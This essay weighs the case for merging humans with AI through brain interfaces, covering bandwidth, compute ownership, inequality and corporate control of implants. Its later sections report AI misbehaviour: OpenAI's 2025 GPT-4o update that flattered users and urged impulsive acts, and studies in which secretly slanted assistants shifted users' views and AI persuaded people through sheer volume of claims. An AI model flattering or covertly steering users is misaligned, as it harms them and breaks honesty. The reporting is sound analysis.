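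Judging an AI's work mostly takes understanding. Someone checking a contract has to see why a clause is dangerous, which takes more than having the text in mind. Sending the text straight to the brain would save little time, because people already read faster than they can weigh what they read. Jiang gives reasons to doubt that anyone will soon upload a bodily skill such as playing the piano, which depends on one person's hands, senses and long practice. He leaves open whether knowledge found in books might be different.

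A person could also spend less time judging by letting an AI check most of the work and raise only the doubtful points. If that cut judging from 25 minutes to 5, the person could handle 6 tasks an hour with an ordinary keyboard. Communicating would then take up half the time instead of a sixth, and a link ten times faster would raise the total to almost 11. So bandwidth starts to matter again once people leave most of the checking to AI. This is the best calculation I can offer for Musk's side, but it weakens the rest of his argument, because the person is taking more of the AI's work on trust.

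### Agents that need only a sentence

Personal agents reduce the benefit of a faster link, because each instruction produces more work. If an agent works for eight hours on the 200-word instruction, dictating it at 150 words a minute instead of typing it saves less than four minutes, and no implant could save more than five. Bigger tasks may need longer instructions, but the instructions grow much more slowly than the work. Jiang writes that when people in a conversation already share the background, the speaker only has to supply what is new, which helps explain why an agent that knows its user can work from a short message.

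A Neuralink demonstration shows how little information a command can need. In October 2026 its engineers spent 72 hours at the home of a participant who had lost his speech, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink : privé de parole, il téléphone de nouveau à sa femme*. They built eight functions, including a link to Grok, the AI made by Musk's company xAI. The man thinks the words "Hey Neuralink" and then a task, and a Grok agent carries it out on his computer on its own. Neuralink presented this as an early illustration of what a faster link between brain and machine would allow. It restores something he had lost, but a healthy person can speak the same few words to a phone and the agent would do the same work, so nearly all of the added capability comes from the agent.

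Premise 1 therefore holds up fairly well for delegation, with or without an implant. Someone who can judge the results can use an AI's capability by asking for what they want. But Musk's worry still applies in a different form, because an agent working alone for eight hours makes many choices that its user never sees. The user gets more done, but a smaller share of the work reflects the user's own decisions.

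### Faithfulness instead of speed

Supporters of merger can answer that speed was never the main benefit, and that a closer link would help the AI do what its user means. This is a better argument than the one from speed. Suppose that, in the example, the AI misunderstands the instruction one time in three and the person has to start again. Each usable result then takes an average of 45 minutes, or 1.33 an hour. An interface that ended the misunderstandings without making any attempt faster would bring the rate back to 2 an hour, an increase of half, whereas stating the task ten times faster adds less than a fifth.

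An implant might let a user steer an AI's work while it is going on, by picking up signals that the user never types. Jiang lists signs of error, attention, fatigue and emotion among the things that a better recording could reveal. An AI that detected its user's sense that something was wrong could stop after a minute, when the user might otherwise have found the mistake at the end of the day.

Jiang also gives the main reason for caution: a brain signal is not yet a decision to express something. People prepare actions and then cancel them. A word can become active in the language system as one of several candidates, and a classifier may detect a preference before the person is willing to stand by it. If the AI acted on all of these, it would follow impulses the person might have rejected a moment later. So the person has to select and confirm, which takes time. More electrodes can bring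 in more candidates without making the person any quicker at confirming them.

Designers of speech implants already face this problem. The essay *Superintelligence, Superintimate* describes a Stanford system that decodes inner speech but switches on only when the user silently thinks the phrase "chitty chitty bang bang". Musk gave a similar assurance about sending thoughts through an interface when he told Wait But Why in 2017, "If you don't will it, it doesn't happen." Requiring intent protects the user, but it limits the link to the speed at which the user can decide what to send.

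Nobody has shown that an AI agent follows a person's intentions better through an implant than through a keyboard. The Grok link is a prototype that one participant has tried, and Neuralink has published no detailed figures on its accuracy or reliability, according to Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026). Simpler methods might also provide much of the benefit. An agent can ask a question before it starts, or show a rough draft after ten minutes. People often learn what they want only after seeing a version they don't like, and until then the brain holds no finished intention for an implant to read.

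### Who has a link so far

Neuralink went from 21 participants in January 2026 to more than 30 by November, nearly three years after its first operation. Trials limit that pace, so it doesn't show how fast surgeons could work once a regulator approved the device. Altman said in October 2025 that 800 million people used ChatGPT every week. That is about eight million for each of the hundred or so people with an implant. Most were using a chatbot, a looser link than merger, but the 10 million downloads of Muse suggest that many will move on to agents without waiting for surgery.

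Musk forecast in 2017 that people without disabilities would be able to use an interface by 2027 at the latest, depending on regulators and on results in patients. Neuralink claims that its best users outperform most people using a mouse, but approval has gone much more slowly. The company's pivotal trial is open only to people with ALS, according to Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026), and Silverman notes that it has not announced how many will take part or when the trial might finish. Any use by healthy people would come after that.

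Other forecasts in the same essay have held up better. Zuckerberg said he would be disappointed if 25 years passed without some progress towards "thinking things to computers", and patients were doing that within ten. A device that needs no surgery, like the one Merge Labs hopes to build, might reach healthy people sooner than an implant, but it would first have to be more useful to them than talking to a phone. Until then, people who want an AI to act for them will reach it through an ordinary phone or computer, and the AI will do the work on machines that most of them don't own.

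## Who owns the computers that the AI runs on

Hardly any of the extra intelligence from a merger would be inside a person's head, although Musk's picture of AI as a further layer of the brain suggests that it would. That picture makes it easy to overlook the second premise, that a person's mind matters more than how many computers they own.

At the end of 2025 OpenAI had data centres with a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts and computing power equal to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by the research institute Epoch AI. That is 1.1 kilowatts for each H100 equivalent, about as much as a small electric heater uses, while a human brain runs on roughly 20 watts. An implant that gave off that much heat could not be worn under the scalp. Chips get more efficient every year, but that improves data centres as well as implants. An implant would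 therefore work as a phone does now, sending messages to and from computers in a data centre.

Each user gets very little of the compute in a data center. OpenAI serves around a billion people, and in 2025 it divided its compute roughly evenly between serving them and its own research and training. On average, about 1,150 users shared one H100's worth of serving compute. If 1,000 researchers (an invented number) had shared the other half equally, each would have had about 870 H100s, a million times the average user's share. If the premise is right, this gap matters much less than it seems to.

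The user in the earlier example handled two tasks an hour. If each task keeps one agent busy for eight hours, that person can direct 16 agents, and the rest of a thousand would be idle. With an AI doing most of the checking, the person could handle six tasks an hour and direct 48 agents. Using all thousand would require either letting agents direct other agents, which means giving up most of the decisions, or hiring about 60 other people to direct 16 agents each. An owner of the computers who hired people would still need their cooperation, which they could refuse.

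### What a thousand times more compute would buy

A simple formula shows how much depends on whether human direction is the bottleneck:

influence = compute^a × cognition^(1 − a)

Compute is the computing power a person can use, and cognition is that person's own ability, including whatever a better link adds to it. The number a, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute counts. The formula is only an illustration and leaves out all other sources of power. Nobody has measured a for influence, which has no unit of measurement.

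If a is 0.5, compute and cognition count equally, and someone with a thousand times more compute has about 32 times the influence, the square root of a thousand. Doubling a person's cognition would be an astonishing achievement for a brain interface, but it would multiply that person's influence by only 1.41. If a is 0.9, the compute advantage multiplies influence by about 500, and doubling cognition multiplies it by 1.07. The last column of the table shows how much more cognition someone would need to match a rival with a thousand times more compute.

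| a | A thousand times the compute | Twice the cognition | Cognition needed to draw level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.0 | 1.87 | 2.2 times |
| 0.3 | 7.9 | 1.62 | 19 times |
| 0.5 | 32 | 1.41 | 1,000 times |
| 0.7 | 126 | 1.23 | 10 million times |
| 0.9 | 501 | 1.07 | 10^27 times |

Premise 2 amounts to the claim that a is small. If a is 0.1, a better link could plausibly make up for a thousandfold disadvantage. At 0.5 it could not, and by 0.9 the idea is absurd.

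Compute counts for more, and a is high, when a task splits into many independent attempts and a machine can quickly check whether one has worked. Examples are searching software for security holes and screening candidate drugs by simulation. Compute counts for less when the result depends on somebody's consent or on events that compute can't speed up. A thousand copies of a negotiator can't make the other side sign sooner. Copies of the same model also tend to produce the same ideas, so the hundredth adds less than the second. Laws can lower a too. In elections it is zero, at least directly, because owning chips doesn't give anyone extra votes.

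Economists use the same formula for a whole economy, replacing compute with machines and buildings, and cognition with labour. In a competitive market, the exponent then equals the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, says this share has historically been between 20 and 40 per cent in the developed world. If compute behaved like past capital, the exponent a would be between 0.2 and 0.4, and a thousandfold advantage in compute would give between 4 and 16 times the influence. Inequality on that scale is familiar, and societies have often kept it in check. It could be worse with AI, which may not behave like past capital.

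The formula also makes merger look better than it should in one respect. Because it multiplies the two quantities, it implies that a person with no judgement would have no influence, however many chips they owned, which stops being true once AI can direct itself.

### Who has the chips

Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* estimates that Google owns about a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022, three quarters of it on chips that Google designed. The other four rely mainly on Nvidia, whose four or five largest customers brought in about half of its data-centre revenue, according to disclosures that Epoch AI uses. The estimates combine such disclosures with analysts' figures and press reports, and they leave out chips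 smuggled into China.

AI companies often don't own the computers they use. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI rents nearly all its compute, mostly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, while Anthropic rents mostly from Amazon and Google. A person who subscribes to one of their models therefore depends on a company that itself rents computers from others. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent one entire data centre, with chips equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, and part of another from its rival xAI. It will pay up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

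Epoch's middle estimates of what the leading developers were using in December 2025, whether they owned it or rented it, are these:

| Developer | Compute used, in millions of H100s | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

They add up to about 6 million, when the world had bought the equivalent of about 20 million. More than half of AI compute was therefore used for other purposes, such as ranking advertisements or running smaller developers' models, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes that no laboratory will dominate. That may not last, because OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025 while the world's tripled. Epoch calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together began with 20% of the total and both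 rates continued, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. Epoch calls this a naive illustration and doubts that the chip industry could keep up.

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, and expect to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Some of this pays for warehouses and other buildings. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) describes a filing in which Alphabet, Google's parent company, lists $1.08 trillion of commitments, some extending past 2031.

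Even these companies are near the limit of what they can pay for out of income. In the first nine months of 2026, the four spent $496.7 billion on fixed assets, almost all of the $498 billion that their operations brought in, according to a Turkish report, *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026). (Fitzgerald counts more than $515 billion for the same months, presumably on a wider definition.) In the latest quarter, the four and Oracle together spent $31.8 billion more than their operations generated, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026), which drew on filings with the US securities regulator. The same article cites a November survey in which 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the big spenders to announce a cut within six months. A cut would slow the growth of compute and might make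 it cheaper to rent, but the companies would still own the chips they had already bought.

In September 2025, Altman said, "Compute infrastructure will be the basis for the economy of the future" (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman’s AI empire will devour as much power as New York*). That week, OpenAI had announced a plan with Nvidia for data centres that would draw up to 10 gigawatts, as much as New York City uses in summer.

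### When capital can do the work

Until now, machines have mostly made workers more valuable. Trammell and Patel give the example of hammers. A person has two hands, so a third hammer adds little, and as hammers pile up, each one earns less for its owner while the worker's labour earns more. This has limited how far the owners of capital can pull ahead. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found, at least for the United States, that firms can't easily replace labour with capital.

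Trammell and Patel expect AI and robots to remove this limit. If robots can build and supervise other robots, their owners can keep adding more without running out of people to operate them. Nearly all income would then go to whoever owned the machines, and a in the formula above would approach 1. Trammell and Patel don't predict when this will happen, only what would follow.

Other economists had made parts of this argument earlier. Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz wrote in 2018 that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to move on to harder ones, but that AI might compete with people at almost all mental work. In 2021 they added that poor countries would lose their usual way of catching up, which is to import equipment for underused workers to use. In a formal model, Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2019) found that automation can widen inequality through income from wealth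 as well as wages.

Wealth is already far more unequal than income. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel give 0.42 for American incomes, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for shareholdings. The highest income figure recorded for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. In 2022, 42% of Americans owned no shares. The poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in property, usually their own home, which does not help build or run an AI.

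*Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht, 2026) argues that labour's share of income falls to nothing only if machines are perfect substitutes for people in every task, or if capital grows for ever without its return dropping below what savers demand. Albrecht thinks each condition holds only under very specific assumptions. Fast progress also makes last year's chips obsolete, so investors need a higher return to cover replacing them, which slows the accumulation of capital. He finds it plausible that capital's share will rise to 50, 60 or even 70 per cent and then level off, with workers still earning something.

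This is a fair criticism of the extreme case, but it doesn't save premise 2. If capital's share is a rough guide to a, then with a share of 70%, a thousandfold advantage in compute would multiply influence by about 126, while doubling cognition would multiply it by 1.23. The guide is rough because the formula assumes that the shares stay fixed. Labour could keep a respectable income in such a world while an ordinary person with an excellent brain interface still had far less influence than the owner of a data centre. An advantage in chips decays within a few years, but only those with enough revenue can afford to keep renewing it. The fourth premise covers whether early winners could reinvest their way to a permanent lead.

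### What people lose when nobody needs them

Work gives people some influence as well as income, because governments and employers have to take some account of those whose work they depend on. AI could remove that dependence. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make this argument in The Intelligence Curse, a series of essays named after the "resource curse", the tendency of many countries rich in oil or minerals to treat their citizens badly.

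Drago and Laine argue that when a government taxes what its citizens earn, good schools and reliable courts pay for themselves by raising earnings. If its revenue comes from natural resources such as oil, it can neglect most people and lose little money. They expect AI to have the same effect on states and companies, but more strongly, because oil runs out and still needs some workers. They suggest watching where tax comes from. Taxes on companies made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. If governments came to rely mainly on taxing AI firms, as Saudi Arabia relies on oil for about 75% of its revenue, that would be a sign that the curse had begun.

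Drago and Laine's own examples show that it is a tendency, not a law. Oman and Equatorial Guinea earned similar sums per person from natural resources, and each had a single autocrat for decades. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Norway did better than either. Its oil fund holds over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 for each citizen. But Norway was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil, and Drago and Laine think few countries could copy it quickly. Rulers in some monarchies built welfare states because they feared revolt, but Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would work against a government with AI surveillance and cheap drones.

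*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar danger without assuming that anyone means to seize power. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people tolerably well because people deliberately steer them, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people to function. American workers receive around 60% of national income, and consumer spending accounts for around 70% of it, so an economy that ignored human wants would soon fail. If AI does the work, most income no longer goes to workers, so they have less to spend and less leverage when they strike. The paper allows for a mild version in which people grow richer while their share of decisions shrinks, so ordinary measures of prosperity would not reveal the change.

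A newer critique, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), points out that such scenarios assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose power. That assumption is open to doubt because the current pace depends heavily on spending that investors are beginning to question. If AI stalled at the level of a capable assistant, people would keep most of the leverage they get from their work, and premise 2 would still hold. But Musk proposed merger as protection against much stronger AI, so supporters of merger can't rely on a stall.

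Merger alone doesn't restore workers' leverage. A nurse or an accountant with a personal AI still needs somebody to hire them, and the employer can rent the same AI directly. The worker can charge only for what they add to the AI.

### The case that judgement stays scarce

Supporters of merger can accept all the ownership figures and still defend premise 2 by arguing that chips will multiply faster than good decisions about how to use them. When one input becomes plentiful, value shifts to the input that is still scarce. Trammell and Patel agree that this would happen if AI leaves people as the bottleneck for some important goods and services. Demand for labour would then soar, and its share of income could even rise. Altman and Pachocki expect people to keep deciding what is worth doing, and write that this role becomes more important as AI grows more capable.

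On this account, merger keeps people in the bottleneck. A person closely linked to an AI can follow and correct its work, and together they can do things that neither could do alone, so employers and governments still need people. Drago and Laine take a similar position in The Intelligence Curse. They want better institutions but don't trust institutions to hold once people have become irrelevant, and they call for decentralised technology that raises people's economic relevance as far as possible. A personal AI that made its owner more employable would be an example.

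This argument is partly right, however much compute an AI has. An AI can find the cheapest way to build a bridge, but it is up to the people who live in a town to decide whether the town should want one. But having authority over their own purposes doesn't give people the money or votes they need to act on them.

A shortage of good judgement doesn't make everyone's judgement valuable. If one expert can supervise 16 agents, and later 48, a hospital group that wants to check AI diagnoses will look for a few dozen excellent doctors rather than thousands of average ones. The best judges would become very powerful, while everyone else would have the same personal AI as before and be consulted less often. To spread power, merger would have to make ordinary people's judgement worth paying for, and it isn't clear how a faster link to AI would do that.

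Competition makes this harder. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on close human oversight to lose to firms that hand decisions to AI, because AI decides faster and at greater scale. A brain interface would narrow the gap, but the bandwidth calculations showed that people spend most of their decision time thinking. A personal agent also records what its user approves and rejects. With enough of these records, an AI might predict most of the user's choices, and a company could then copy the user's judgement.

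Premise 2 is reasonable for the AI of 2026, when human reviewers still catch serious mistakes and directing many agents is hard work. It gets weaker as AI improves, which is a problem for an argument about what to do when AI becomes far more capable than people.

### Sharing out the compute

If minds can't make up for missing chips, the other possibility is to spread the chips. The computer scientist Boaz Barak recalls in *All Watched Over* (Windows on Theory, 2026) that this has happened once before. In the 1960s, computers were huge machines made by companies such as IBM, and much of the American left hated them as part of the military establishment. A group of hobbyists in California thought that small, cheap computers could free people, and their movement led to the Apple II and the personal computer.

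Barak doesn't expect this to happen again on its own. More intelligence comes from more compute, data and electricity, so AI systems are growing larger and moving into bigger data centres. He fears that power could by default become concentrated in a few organisations or in the AI itself. But he insists that this is a choice, because people and legislators can decide how much efficiency to give up for individual freedom. He warns that centralised means may not lead to a decentralised future unless developers design AI to spread power from the start.

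Personal computers never gave a household as much computing power as IBM had. They were useful because even a small machine could write a letter or keep accounts without anyone's permission. A modest AI running locally could give people the same sort of independence. But if they had to hold off someone with a thousand times more compute, the difference in computing power would matter.

Three kinds of policy could change the ratio, or at least soften its effects. Governments could tax the owners of compute and pay everyone a cash dividend. They could also give each person a share of the compute, or build publicly owned computers.

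Trammell and Patel favour high, progressive taxes on capital, particularly on large inheritances. They argue that only redistributing capital itself will keep what they call real power widely spread. They acknowledge that governments would have to cooperate, because capital can move abroad easily. Albrecht objects that as long as workers and machines still produce things together, a tax that discourages investment leaves workers with less equipment and lower wages. His objection is strongest during the transition, which is also when a tax would be easiest to pass, because voters still have some economic weight. Norway's fund shows that the right sort of state can hold the assets on behalf of its citizens.

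In a May 2024 podcast interview, Altman wondered whether the future might hold something like a universal basic compute instead of a universal basic income. Everyone would receive a share of a future model's capacity, which they could use, sell or give to someone doing cancer research. The idea does not appear in his 2026 plan with Pachocki, which calls for everyone to have as much AI as they need.

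At the end of 2025, the world's compute equaled that of 20 million H100s. If governments had taken 10% of it and divided it equally among eight billion people as a basic compute, each person could have used one H100 for about 22 seconds a day. OpenAI's average user already had about 75 seconds, so the scheme would have mattered mainly to people with no access at all. Giving everyone 75 seconds would have taken about 7 million H100s, a third of the world's stock. Giving each person an agent that used one H100 all day would have taken 400 times the stock. If compute kept tripling every year, it would reach that level in five to six years, but Epoch doubts that growth can continue at such a pace without a dramatic change in the economy.

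Basic compute therefore falls far short of making one person a match for a large company, but it looks better if people pool their shares. The same 10% in one place comes to 2 million H100s, more than OpenAI was using at the time. A union, a city or a patients' group could run serious research on a small part of it. This requires people to keep their shares, and Altman's version lets them sell. When Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in 1992, many sold them cheaply to buyers who were building large stakes. Someone who needs the rent money would do the same with compute. A rule against selling would prevent this, but it would also take away the cash that makes the scheme attractive to poor people.

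Public computers avoid the problem of people selling their shares, because no individual owns a share. Existing programmes are small and mostly serve researchers. Britain's Isambard-AI, which opened in Bristol in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips in the same class as the H100, about 0.3% of what OpenAI was using at the end of that year. The British government has said it will expand its public AI computing twentyfold by 2030, but OpenAI's compute grew about 17 times in the two years to the end of 2025. A machine the size of Isambard-AI lets universities study AI and check some of what companies claim about it. It couldn't give a whole population personal agents, and if a government built one that could, the government's control of it would also be a worry.

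Pooling shares and building public machines both give people influence as members of a group that can act together. Musk's argument was about individuals who are each strong enough to look after themselves, and the distribution of chips offers little support for that. Any share a person receives will also run on someone else's machine, and whoever runs the machine can set the terms.

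## What the company that runs the interface can control

Premise 3 is that no firm or government can steer or withdraw the capability that a person gains from a merger. This is currently false for firms. Companies run nearly every part of the connection between a person and an AI, and they have already changed it or let it fail, usually without meaning any harm. Competition and law might still make the premise true, but they would have to address several kinds of control.

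### The layers between a person and an AI

Suppose a woman with a speech implant silently says, "Order more tablets from the cheapest pharmacy." Electrodes in the device pick up her nerve activity. Firmware, the software built into the device, cleans up the signal and transmits it, and a decoder turns it into words. An AI model running in somebody's data centre then interprets the request, compares pharmacies and picks one. It places the order through her account, which holds her address, payment card and past requests.

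Someone with a phone agent has much the same arrangement, with the phone in place of the implant and typing or speech recognition in place of the decoder. One company can run all six layers, or six companies can run one each.

| Layer | What its operator can read | How it can filter or steer | How it can charge or withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device | Whatever the sensors pick up | Choose which signals to record | Stop supplying batteries and spare parts |
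| Firmware | The signal before any decoding | Discard part of the signal, or block other companies' software | Stop issuing updates |
| Decoder | Attempted words and movements | Set the vocabulary, and how sure the software must be before it acts | Stop maintaining the software |
| Model | Requests and their background | Rank the options, add hidden instructions, refuse tasks | Keep the best model for those who pay more |
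| Account | Payments, contacts and history | Limit what the agent remembers and which services it can use | Raise the price or close the account |
| Cloud | Records of use, and sometimes the content | Ration or slow the service | Cut off the company that runs the model |

The operator of a decoder could influence the order with a very small change. If the woman's signal fits the names of two pharmacies equally well, the software picks one using a rule the operator wrote. The woman could check the name on a screen before the order went out, but a closely merged AI is attractive because she wouldn't have to.

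A decoder also needs regular recalibration, because brain signals drift. If an operator stopped providing the recalibration software, the link would get worse even if no one switched it off. Laws on brain data mostly restrict what companies may collect and share, so they do little to prevent a company from steering users or neglecting the decoder.

### When a company stops supporting an implant

In 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration approved the Argus II, an implant that gives some blind people a crude form of sight by turning images into electrical pulses. Its maker, Second Sight Medical Products, ran into financial trouble and began to phase it out in 2019. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hundreds of visually impaired patients left stranded by obsolete vision software*, the company wrote to patients that it would focus on a brain implant for blindness and would continue customer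 service. In March 2020 it laid off most of its 108 employees, according to Healthcare Packaging's *Second Sight Leaves Patients with Obsolete Implants*. Fierce Biotech reported that by early 2022 the more than 350 people with the implant could no longer get upgrades or repairs.

Barbara Campbell had used her Second Sight retinal implant for four years when it beeped and shut down as she was changing trains in a New York subway station, according to an investigation by the magazine IEEE Spectrum, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Second Sight’s Retinal Implants Are Now Obsolete and Unsupported*. Other users still had working implants but could lose their sight for good if one wire broke, according to Science Friday. A dead implant can also interfere with MRI scans, and removing it can be painful or expensive, according to the IEEE Spectrum report, quoted by BioEdge.

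Second Sight merged in 2022 with Nano Precision Medical, whose shareholders took 77% of the combined company and whose weight-loss implants became its main business. MedTech Dive reports that Cortigent, the unit that inherited the vision implants, was down to seven employees at its last count and has acknowledged that the layoffs made it harder to support users. The company's brain implant, Orion, seems to be moving to yet another owner, according to *Orion Cortical Implant Finds Yet Another Home* (Koff, 2026). People who accepted a device from one company have come to depend on companies they never chose.

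Rita Leggett lost a brain implant that she had come to feel was part of her after the company that made it, NeuroVista, ran out of money. She had had severe epilepsy from the age of three. In 2010, when she was 49, she joined an Australian trial of the implant, which read her brain activity and warned her when a seizure was likely so that she could take a drug in time. She had been having about three seizures a month and had none in the two years of the trial, according to the Miami Herald's *Tiny computer in woman’s brain changed her life*. The implant's battery would last only three years. Leggett offered to buy the device, and her husband was willing to take out a second mortgage to pay for it, but surgeons removed it.

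*How I became myself after merging with a computer* is a case study based on interviews with one participant, Leggett, over six years. She felt more capable of acting for herself with the implant and suffered lasting trauma after its removal. Marcello Ienca, one of the ethicists behind the study, has compared removing such a device without consent to removing an organ. By some accounts, though, Leggett agreed to the operation, and her doctors let her keep the implant as long as they could. With the company gone, nobody would have been able to help if a wire broke or the wound became infected.

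*Embodiment and Estrangement* reports interviews with participants in the trial. One patient, evidently Leggett, said of the implant that "it became me", while another had the opposite experience. Leggett's attachment is what supporters of merger hope for. Her device only gave warnings and did not act for her, yet she regarded it as part of herself. The more completely a merger succeeds, the more a person loses when the company fails, and the more that person would pay to prevent it.

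### The GPT-4o update

An update to a model can change millions of people's assistants within a day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one that went wrong. On Thursday 24 April 2025 the company began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, behaviour that AI researchers call sycophancy. By Sunday staff could see that something was wrong, and late that night they edited the system prompt, a set of instructions that users do not normally see. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

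About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Not all of them will have used the new version in those few days, but those who did had not asked for the change. OpenAI had not announced it beforehand because it expected the effect to be subtle.

The fault came partly from an attempt to give people what they liked. In training, software scores a model's answers on several measures and adjusts the model to produce answers that score higher. For this update, OpenAI added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the influence of the main score, which had kept flattery in check. A small number of users tried the new version before launch and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that its behaviour was "slightly off", but the company launched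 it anyway and later called that the wrong decision.

OpenAI found the problem quickly, undid the change and published a fairly frank account of it. It promised to block launches over faults in behaviour, announce even subtle changes and let users choose among several personalities. Still, only the company could make or reverse the change. The case is also awkward for merger because the faulty version agreed with its users more than the old one did. Someone who wants an AI to be an extension of their will may see an assistant that always agrees as more loyal, even as it serves them worse.

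According to *Playing with the dials of belief*, outsiders know little about how the providers of AI assistants choose the assistants' settings, how often they change them, or what the overall effects are.

### Whether an assistant changes what its users think

OpenAI's update was an accident, and its effects were easy to see. A company could also slant an assistant on purpose. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people would notice such a slant and whether it would change their minds. The researchers asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The others had an assistant that offered to finish their sentences, using GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. For half of the people with an assistant, the researchers secretly added a sentence or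 two to the text sent to the model, telling it to argue that social media was good. For the other half, they told it to argue that social media was bad.

People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue in its favour. Afterwards, 45% of them said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the unaided writers. The assistant that was critical of social media had a similar effect in the other direction. Laziness does not explain much of this, because the participants wrote 63% of their sentences without help, and the effect on their writing also appeared among people who took four to six minutes over the task. Only 10% of those who already agreed with the assistant, and 30% of those who disagreed, noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced.

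Jakesch and colleagues deliberately made the bias strong, chose a topic on which few people have entrenched views, and measured opinion within minutes. Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues have since tested the idea on more divisive subjects, including the death penalty and whether felons should vote. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two experiments with 2,582 people, in which participants' attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position. Naaman told Scientific American that the team had warned people about the bias, before or after they wrote, and "nothing helped". The suggestions also moved people more than ready-made arguments did, according to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, perhaps because people adjust their views to match what they have written.

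An assistant can also affect which subjects come to mind. In the experiment behind *Reactive Writers* (2026), an assistant that favoured social media more often suggested writing about global connections or access to news, while a critical one more often suggested addiction and bullying. The topics people wrote about shifted to match, without the assistant having to persuade them through argument.

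Suspicion does offer some protection against persuasion by AI. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment with 2,144 Americans in the winter of 2025–26, in which a ChatGPT model tried to talk people out of views on economic policy that most economists reject. The model was less persuasive with people who had first been told that its training data was skewed towards the opposing party. A pointed warning about political enemies seems to work better than general advice to be careful. People are unlikely to think of a personal agent as an enemy, especially if they regard it as part of themselves.

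The most thorough test so far is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from Oxford University and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, first released in June 2026. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, each person rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, held a text conversation with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. Some of the human persuaders were competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters had voted on which topics to argue, had spent about eight paid hours preparing and could win prizes of up to £1,000.

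| Persuader | Average shift in agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| AI (first two experiments) | 13.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |

In the fourth experiment, people received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI about the charity gave 21.3 pence more than people who had chatted about something unrelated, and those who had talked to professional canvassers gave 6.6 pence more.

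The effects had mostly faded when the researchers contacted people from the first three experiments again five to ten months later. Among those who replied, the shift caused by the AI had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the shift caused by humans from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. A single conversation therefore changes most people only briefly. Someone with a personal agent would talk to it daily, and nobody yet knows whether daily conversations sustain the effect or add to it.

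The AI's advantage seems to have come from writing more, and faster, than the debaters. It wrote about 294 words per reply, almost instantly, whereas the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how much people changed their views, and the number of accurate claims predicted it less well. People could also barely tell when their partner was making things up. If volume is what persuades, the faster link Musk hopes for might make an AI more persuasive by letting it put more into a person's mind per minute, unless the link also gave the person more time to weigh what arrived. No experiment has tested this with a brain interface, and reading speed already limits how much text anyone can take in.

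Scale matters too. The canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. If one in a thousand of them (an invented share) had talked to it about politics once a week, it would have held 500,000 political conversations a week, as many as 50 such canvassers had held of any kind in their careers.

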